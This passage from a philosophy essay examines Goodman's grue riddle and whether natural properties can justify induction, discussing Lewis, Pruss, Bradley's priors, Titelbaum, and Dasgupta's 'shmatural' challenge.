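"New Work" does not contain this reply to Goodman, though Lewis's name is closely attached to it. Lewis does mention grue several times there. He puts it on the list of rejected universals and remarks that grueness does not make for resemblance among all its instances. The two passages closest to Goodman's riddle both concern interpretation, that is, what words and thoughts are about.

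The first replies to an argument by Hilary Putnam. Suppose the only constraint on what our words refer to is that our best theory should come out true. Putnam pointed out that almost any consistent theory is true under countless bizarre assignments of things to words, so our words would have no definite reference. Lewis answers that some properties are more *eligible* than others to be what a word refers to, and that eligibility depends on naturalness. Grueness is "not an absolutely ineligible referent", he writes, since he has just referred to it. But other things being equal, an interpretation on which a word means grue is worse than one on which it means blue.

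In the second passage, Lewis applies the idea to thought. When we try to work out what a person believes and wants from how they respond to their evidence, he shows that perverse interpretations can fit the behaviour perfectly, because odd beliefs can compensate for odd desires. To exclude these interpretations we need principles of charity, which require us to attribute attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived that person's life. These principles, he writes, will "impute a bias toward believing that things are green rather than grue". They will also lead us to attribute a desire for long life, rather than a desire for long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life lasting an even number of weeks.

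Lewis treats Saul Kripke's puzzle about addition in the same way. "Quadding" gives the same answers as adding for small numbers, but gives 5 if any number exceeds a certain bound. A pupil who has worked only with small numbers has not shown which of the two they intend. Lewis answers that quadding is "worse by a disjunction", so the pupil intends to add unless something counts in favour of quadding.

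Quine attributes our preference for projecting green over grue to evolution, but Lewis denies that the match between our thoughts and natural properties is a contingent fact of psychology. In his view, part of what makes a thought about a particular property is that the property is fairly natural, so an interpreter who found grue-beliefs everywhere would have misunderstood what beliefs are.

Neither passage gives the gemologist a reason to expect a green emerald. Under the principle of charity, we should attribute a bias towards green to people because we regard that bias as reasonable, but the philosopher Darren Bradley has observed that Lewis assumes it is reasonable without defending it. The solution often attributed to Lewis, that evidence supports hypotheses about natural properties better than rival hypotheses about unnatural ones, is therefore largely a later construction from his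 ideas.

### Is green natural enough?

That construction has trouble with Goodman's own example because green is far from perfectly natural. Lewis thought it unlikely that any colour is a universal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ted Sider worries that green and grue may both have only infinitely long definitions in terms of perfectly natural properties. If so, they would be equally natural when judged by the length of their definitions.

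Pruss (2021), in *Naturalness and induction*, develops the point with an example. Roughly, a thing is green if the visible light it emits or reflects has a marked peak at a wavelength of around 540 nanometres. But a red LED is white by reflected light when it is switched off, so a proper definition must specify normal conditions and how emission and reflection combine under them. "Eblack" (emitting no visible light) and "ewhite" (emitting white light) are much easier to define. Pruss then calls a thing *eblite* if it exists wholly before 2100 and is eblack, or exists wholly after 2100 and is ewhite.

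Every snowflake so far has been eblite. If eblite is natural enough for induction, we should expect next century's snowflakes to glow white. If it is not, then neither is green, because green is physically more complicated.

One reply is that we should use naturalness only to compare hypotheses that compete to explain the same evidence, not as a threshold that a predicate must meet. "All emeralds are green" competes with "all emeralds are grue", and green is simpler than grue. "All snowflakes are eblack" competes with "all snowflakes are eblite", and eblack is simpler than eblite. We don't need to compare green with eblite, because the hypotheses that use them don't compete.

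This deals with the snowflakes, but green and eblite can compete directly. Every healthy spring leaf so far has been both green and eblite. If leaves that grow after 2100 gave off a white glow strong enough to mask the green light they reflect, they would be eblite and not green, so the two hypotheses about leaves conflict. The eblite hypothesis is simpler. To keep the green hypothesis, we have to let "all leaves are eblack" eliminate the eblite hypothesis first, and add a rule that an eliminated hypothesis cannot eliminate others. The rule is sensible, but it means pairwise comparisons of naturalness are not enough.

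Definitional simplicity is also a poor guide to naturalness in other cases. Gómez Sánchez considers pain, which very different physical states might produce in humans, octopuses and aliens. If we define pain by a finite list of all those states, deleting a few items makes the definition shorter, but the property it defines is plainly less natural than pain. Similarly, if we define green by listing every microscopic structure that makes a thing green, deleting one that nobody has encountered yet could give us a property that has a simpler definition than green and still fits every green thing examined so far.

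Pruss suggests measuring complexity in terms of the properties that are natural "for us", meaning the ones we can observe directly. Green is then simpler than both grue and eblite. But he admits that it is a deep puzzle why we should trust induction on such properties. His short answer is that it is human nature to do so, and that our nature sets our standards of reasoning. This gives up much of what made Lewis's proposal attractive, because the preference for green now depends on facts about us.

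Gómez Sánchez tries to keep naturalness objective while extending it to everyday properties. She holds that a property is natural if it appears in a law of nature, and she counts even "spinach is iron-rich" as a law. Her account looks circular because Lewis used natural properties to explain laws, but she avoids the circularity by building up the laws in stages.

At the first stage, systems compete as they do in Lewis's theory, but they may use predicates for non-fundamental properties, though the complexity of the definitions counts against them. The winning system supplies the level-1 laws. The next stage repeats the competition with a basic vocabulary that also includes the predicates in the level-1 laws and a predicate for being such a law. Each round makes further properties easy to define.

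By some later stage, green may have a short definition: a thing is green if it has some property that, according to the lower-level laws, typically makes things reflect light of a certain sort. It no longer matters how many microscopic structures do this, or how long their descriptions would be in the language of fundamental physics. "All emeralds are green" and "all sapphires are blue" can then be candidates for laws.

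Generalizations about green and blue have grue-like rivals that carry roughly the same information. Call a thing a "gremerald" if it is an emerald observed before the year 3000 or a sapphire not observed before then, and set t at the year 3000. If emeralds are green and sapphires are blue, all gremeralds are grue. But the shortest definition of grue would arguably contain the definitions of both green and blue, so a system that uses grue is more complex and loses to one that uses green and blue.

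This is a better answer to Pruss than any measure based on fundamental physics alone, because it explains how green can be natural despite its physical complexity. It still relies on a basic list of fundamental properties, which Gómez Sánchez does not try to explain. Her system, like Lewis's best system, also depends on everything in space and time. If the emeralds still underground are blue, "all emeralds are green" will be too inaccurate to count as a law, but green could remain a natural property because of the laws about leaves, paints and traffic lights. The gemologist could therefore be certain that green is natural and grue is not, without knowing the colour of emerald 2.

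## Does calling green "natural" beg the question?

Even if a gemologist is certain that green is natural and grue is not, she still needs a principle that connects naturalness to belief. Bradley (2020) gives the fullest defence of one in *Naturalness as a Constraint on Priors*. The principle is that hypotheses on which the world is uniform in its natural properties should have higher *prior probabilities*, or priors, than their rivals. A hypothesis's prior is its probability before the evidence comes in.

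### Two emeralds and three sets of priors

Suppose there are only two emeralds, each either green or blue. Emerald 1 is examined before t, and emerald 2 only afterwards. There are four possible cases, and the table shows three ways of assigning priors to them.

| Emerald 1 | Emerald 2 | Equal priors | Priors favouring a single colour | Priors favouring all grue or all bleen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
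| Green | Green | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Green | Blue | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Blue | Green | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Blue | Blue | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Probability that emerald 2 is green, once we see that emerald 1 is | | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

When we see that emerald 1 is green, we cross out the two cases in which it is blue and scale up the probabilities of the other two so that they add up to 1. With equal priors, the probability that emerald 2 is green stays at 1/2, so we have learned nothing about emerald 2. With priors that favour a single colour, the probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

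Carnap at first hoped to justify priors of this second sort by the form of sentences, since "all emeralds are green" is simpler than "emerald 1 is green and emerald 2 is blue". But a grue speaker can express the second hypothesis as "all emeralds are grue", and has to express the first as "emerald 1 is grue and emerald 2 is bleen". If grue speakers also give higher priors to simpler sentences, they end up with the last column, and seeing a green emerald lowers their probability that the next one is green to 1/3.

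We cannot use the observation to choose between the columns, because it eliminates the same two cases from each. Adding more observations to the notebook would not help either, because they would not change the ratio that the priors set between the probabilities of the green and grue hypotheses.

Bradley adapts the remedy that Lewis used to stop invented predicates from trivialising his own theory of laws. We first write each hypothesis in terms of perfectly natural properties, then judge how simple it is. Bradley assumes for the sake of the example that green and blue are perfectly natural. "All emeralds are green" then stays as it is, but "all emeralds are grue" becomes "all emeralds are green if examined before t and blue otherwise". The green hypothesis is simpler, so it gets the higher prior.

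Rewording a hypothesis cannot change its prior under this rule. "All emeralds are grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise" is a roundabout way of claiming that all emeralds are green. Once we translate it, it is simpler than "all emeralds are green if examined before t and blue otherwise", even though the original wording is just as long and uses less natural predicates.

The rule ranks the hypotheses without fixing exact fractions, but a ranking is enough here. If each single-colour case has prior probability p and the two mixed cases share the rest equally, then the probability that emerald 2 is green, given that emerald 1 is green, is 2p, which is more than 1/2 whenever p is more than 1/4.

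### Why not rely on our senses?

In later work, Carnap restricted induction to concepts that are basic to one of our senses, as colour concepts are to sight. "Green" meets this condition and "grue" does not. Bradley objects that this makes rational belief depend on our bodies. If somebody's eyes acquired receptors for infrared light, their basic concepts would change, and on Carnap's view their priors about the world should change too, though it is hard to see why. A follower of Carnap could accept that each kind of creature has its own standards, and add that humans largely agree because they have the same sense organs. Bradley admits he has no decisive objection to this.

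Bradley's main example in favour of naturalness is jade. Samples of jade look and feel alike, so the concept is fairly basic to our senses, but they belong to two different minerals. Jaegwon Kim concluded that jade is not projectible, and used this to argue against laws about higher-level properties, which can have different underlying physical structures. His opponent Jerry Fodor believed in such laws, so he had a motive to defend projecting "jade", but he never argued that jade is projectible because it is basic to our senses. Bradley knows of nobody on Fodor's side who has.

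This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kim and Fodor knew that jade is two minerals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers people who lived before the mineralogist Alexis Damour discovered this in the nineteenth century. They had no reason to be more cautious in generalising about jade than about turquoise. But if rational confidence depends on how natural a property really is, they should have been more cautious anyway. Bradley can avoid this result because he applies his rule only to "transparent" concepts, which give us a direct grasp of the properties they pick out. But then people who don't know what jade is made of cannot use the rule to decide how confident to be.

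Bradley thinks nothing explains why rational priors should favour natural properties. He compares this to asking why water is H2O, where we can only answer that this is what water is. We can still support the principle by judging cases, as ethicists do with basic moral principles. Suppose an object has a certain fundamental physical property and also looks a certain way to certain creatures. Bradley thinks it gives more support to the claim that all objects of its kind have the property than to the claim that they all look that way to those creatures. That seems right, but the case only supports favouring fundamental physical properties over appearances. Carnap's rule and Bradley's both prefer green to grue, so the case gives a defender of grue no reason to adopt either.

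### Priors from laws

The philosopher Michael Huemer reached similar priors in a way that fits Armstrong's theory of laws. He proposed that we assign equal probabilities at the most basic level of explanation. If laws govern events, laws are more basic than events. Suppose there are three possible laws: every emerald is certain to be green, every emerald is certain to be blue, or every emerald has an even chance of being either. Each law gets a prior of 1/3. In Bradley's simplified version, the even-chance law covers only the two mixed cases, which again gives priors of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

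Bradley notes that an even-chance law could also produce two emeralds of the same colour, which strengthens the preference for uniformity. If we include those outcomes, each single-colour case has a prior of 5/12 and each mixed case 1/12. Seeing that emerald 1 is green then raises the probability that emerald 2 is green to 5/6.

If laws only summarise events, as Lewis thought, then events are more basic than laws, and we should assign a probability of 1/4 to each of the four cases. Observing emerald 1 would then teach us nothing about emerald 2. Huemer took this as a reason to believe in laws that govern. Bradley considers it the best argument for universals, but he thinks that Lewis's followers can get the same priors from the simplicity of natural descriptions.

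Huemer's result depends on which laws are on the list. Suppose we add a law that every emerald is certain to be grue and another that every emerald is certain to be bleen, and give each of the five laws a prior of 1/5. All four cases have a prior of 1/4, so observing emerald 1 gives us no evidence about emerald 2. Bradley acknowledges that we need naturalness to keep such laws off the list.

### How could anyone tell which properties are natural?

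Titelbaum (2010) proves a more general version of Goodman's result in *Not Enough There There*. Given some evidence and two hypotheses that are logically independent of each other, we can always construct a language in which swapping certain predicates turns each hypothesis into the other but leaves the evidence equivalent to what it was. A purely formal rule would therefore have to treat the hypotheses alike. If the evidence favours one of them, some properties must count as special before the evidence comes in.

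Titelbaum argues that treating natural properties as the special ones does not remove the problem. He imagines Pedro, who needs a list of natural properties to find out which of two hypotheses his evidence favours. If it is an empirical matter which properties are natural, Pedro has to work out the list from his evidence, but to do that he already needs to know what his evidence favours. This is a sharper version of the circle that Quine accepted when he used science to defend induction.

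Pedro cannot use a word's familiarity to show that it names a natural property, because in the late eighteenth century "phlogiston" was an established term and "oxygen" was Lavoisier's new one. He might instead start with a provisional list of natural properties, then adjust the list and his judgements about evidence until they agree. If everyone who did this ended up preferring green, whatever list they started from, the procedure would have to be biased towards green. If people ended up with different preferences, the procedure would not have found an objective answer.

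Bradley replies that for any fully described world, we can know a priori which of its properties are natural. Suppose each of several physics textbooks described a different possible world. A reader of the one about a Newtonian world could work out that mass is perfectly natural there and that momentum is not, without knowing whether that world is the actual one. Pedro can therefore set his priors first and use his evidence only to eliminate worlds.

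This breaks the circle if readers can identify natural properties by reflection. Bradley does not explain how they do it, and his method does not compare worlds with entirely different fundamental properties, such as a Newtonian world and a quantum one. Titelbaum had already questioned our intuitions about such matters. "Grue" may seem suspect because its definition treats things differently depending on when somebody examines them, but Aristotelian physicists believed for centuries that an object's natural motion depended on place, straight below the moon and circular in the heavens. Even if we could explain why some properties strike us as natural, we would still need to know why we should project those. By Goodman's symmetry argument, somebody could rewrite every textbook in grue-like terms, and a reader raised on them might find different properties natural.

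### Can explanation replace naturalness?

Brian Hedden holds that evidence supports the hypotheses that explain it best, and he doubts that naturalness matters to many ordinary inferences. Dark clouds are a reason to expect rain, but being about to get rain is not obviously a more natural property than being about to stay dry. Bradley replies that naturalness directly affects only our priors. Our evidence about the weather includes memories of earlier dark clouds that brought rain, and we need the right priors to learn from those memories.

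Bradley also argues that Hedden needs naturalness himself. The green and grue hypotheses fit the gemologist's notebook equally well, so if one is a better explanation, it must be better for some other reason, such as simplicity. If Hedden means simplicity of wording, grue speakers can claim it for their hypothesis. If he means simplicity in terms of concepts basic to our senses, he has adopted Carnap's theory. Bradley thinks he should mean simplicity in terms of natural properties. This is a good argument that explanation cannot replace a privileged vocabulary, but it does not show why the privileged vocabulary should be the natural one.

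### Natural and "shmatural" properties

Shamik Dasgupta raises this question against everyone who thinks natural properties are objectively special and that our theories ought to use them, and calls it the "problem of missing value" in *Realism and the Absence of Value*. Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, states the challenge in terms of "shmatural" properties, which are related to natural ones as grue and bleen are to green and blue. Realists about natural properties have to explain why natural properties should guide belief and shmatural ones should not.

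Likeness has a grue-like counterpart, as the grue speaker's version of "same" showed, so a realist who answers that natural properties make things alike must then explain why ordinary likeness matters more. The same problem arises for laws and rationality. If rational priors favour uniformity in natural properties, we can call priors "shmational" when they favour uniformity in shmatural ones. People who use the last column of the table are perfectly shmational, and calling them irrational only repeats that they do not use our standard.

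Dasgupta agrees that we should project green, but he denies that realists can explain why. His own explanation appeals to our preferences. He suggests returning to a view like Goodman's, that the world is a "structureless mess" and we supply the categories.

One simple reply is that favouring natural properties is part of what "rational" means. P. F. Strawson defended induction similarly, arguing that relying on it is part of what "reasonable" means. Sider finds this unsatisfying. He imagines people who, with every black raven they see, become more confident that the next one will not be black. They could call their habit "reasonable" and defend it as Strawson defended ours, so the choice between the two practices would look like an arbitrary choice about how to use a word.

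Sider's own answer is a theory of objectivity. In his view, a claim fails to be objective only if one of its words could have had another meaning that did the same job, was equally natural, and changed whether the claim was true. For example, some bars sell an "appletini" as a martini, and purists refuse to call it one. Either use of "martini" would serve the word's purpose and neither is more natural, so whether an appletini is a martini is not an objective matter. Suppose, however, that Mars contains one atom of lithium, and let "lithium-minus" be true of all lithium except that atom. If "lithium" had meant lithium-minus, "there is lithium on Mars" would have been false. But whether there is lithium on Mars is still an objective matter, because lithium-minus is such an unnatural property.

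He then assumes that the correct account of what we ought to aim for in science will mention natural properties. The rival "ought", which mentions shmatural properties instead, is much less natural than ours, so, like lithium-minus, it does not threaten the objectivity of the claim that scientists ought to look for laws about natural properties.

This answer uses naturalness to defend the importance of naturalness, and Dasgupta could complain that the claim is not "shmobjective". Sider replies that a realist has no reason to care. He says he aims only to show that realists can reasonably remain unconvinced by Dasgupta, and does not expect to persuade Dasgupta or anyone undecided. He also suggests that we ought to look for such laws because many of them are true in our world. That doesn't help the gemologist who, before t, wants to know whether the emeralds still underground obey one of them.

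Andrews (2023), in *Realism and the Value of Explanation*, tries to answer Dasgupta while accepting, like Bradley, that nothing explains why natural properties matter. He asks Dasgupta why our preferences should guide our theories, since calling some properties "preferred" does not show that we ought to use them. If Dasgupta answers that preferences at least explain where value comes from, Andrews asks why value must have an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly casts doubt on whether any claim about what is good for its own sake could meet Dasgupta's standard. These replies weaken the demand for an explanation, but a person who preferred shmatural properties could also refuse to explain their preference.

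Other realists try to explain why theories in natural terms are better. *The Value of Naturalness* explores three accounts. The first holds that this is part of the nature of explanation, the second that it is part of the nature of objective value, and the third appeals to the theoretical role of naturalness. The first account is attractive because scientists want explanations. But if explanation by its nature favours natural properties, some grue-like counterpart of explanation favours shmatural ones, and we would need to know why scientists should want explanation rather than its counterpart.

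A later critic argues that the existing replies have largely failed, because answering Dasgupta's challenge requires a more intuitive source of value than they provide. The critic's own solution still treats natural properties as a basic source of value. Gómez Sánchez expects the explanation to mention facts about us, such as that we value truth and have limited access to evidence. She accepts that this may make her notion of naturalness less objective, but doubts that principles about induction would therefore lose their authority.

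### Testing predictions instead of predicates

A 2025 proposal locates the fault in what a hypothesis predicts, without relying on privileged predicates. Suppose a birdwatcher predicts that she will see a black kite if and only if Senegal win a football match. If she sees one and Senegal win, her prediction is correct but arbitrary, because her evidence about the bird was independent of her evidence about the match.

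The justification of P depends on that of Q if every part of our evidence that establishes P also establishes Q. A prediction of the form "P if and only if Q" is arbitrary if we have justified both P and Q but neither justification depends on the other.

"All emeralds are grue" entails that there is a green emerald if and only if there is an emerald that somebody examined before t. The gemologist knows the colour of emerald 1 from looking at it and the date from a calendar. A misprint in the calendar would cast doubt on the date but not on the colour, so the prediction is arbitrary. "All emeralds are green" entails that there is a *grue* emerald if and only if there is an emerald that somebody examined before t. This prediction is not arbitrary, because the gemologist needs both the colour and the date to establish that emerald 1 is grue, and the same evidence establishes that somebody examined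 it before t. Translating the hypotheses and their predictions into the grue speaker's language makes no difference, because the test concerns the evidence and not the wording.

Grue speakers might insist that they can see that a stone is grue without knowing the date. Human eyes do not seem to work that way, but if we use this fact to answer them, the test depends on our senses much as Carnap's did.

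There is also a formal difficulty, because "all emeralds are green" entails its own arbitrary prediction: there is a green emerald if and only if either somebody examined an emerald before t, or there are emeralds and all of them are green. Each half can be established without the other, the first by the colour of emerald 1 and the second by the calendar and the stone's crystal structure. The green hypothesis therefore also fails the test as defined above.

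We could exclude such contrived predictions by allowing only simple statements for P and Q. But which statements are simple depends on the language we start from, so we would again need a reason to prefer "green" to "grue".
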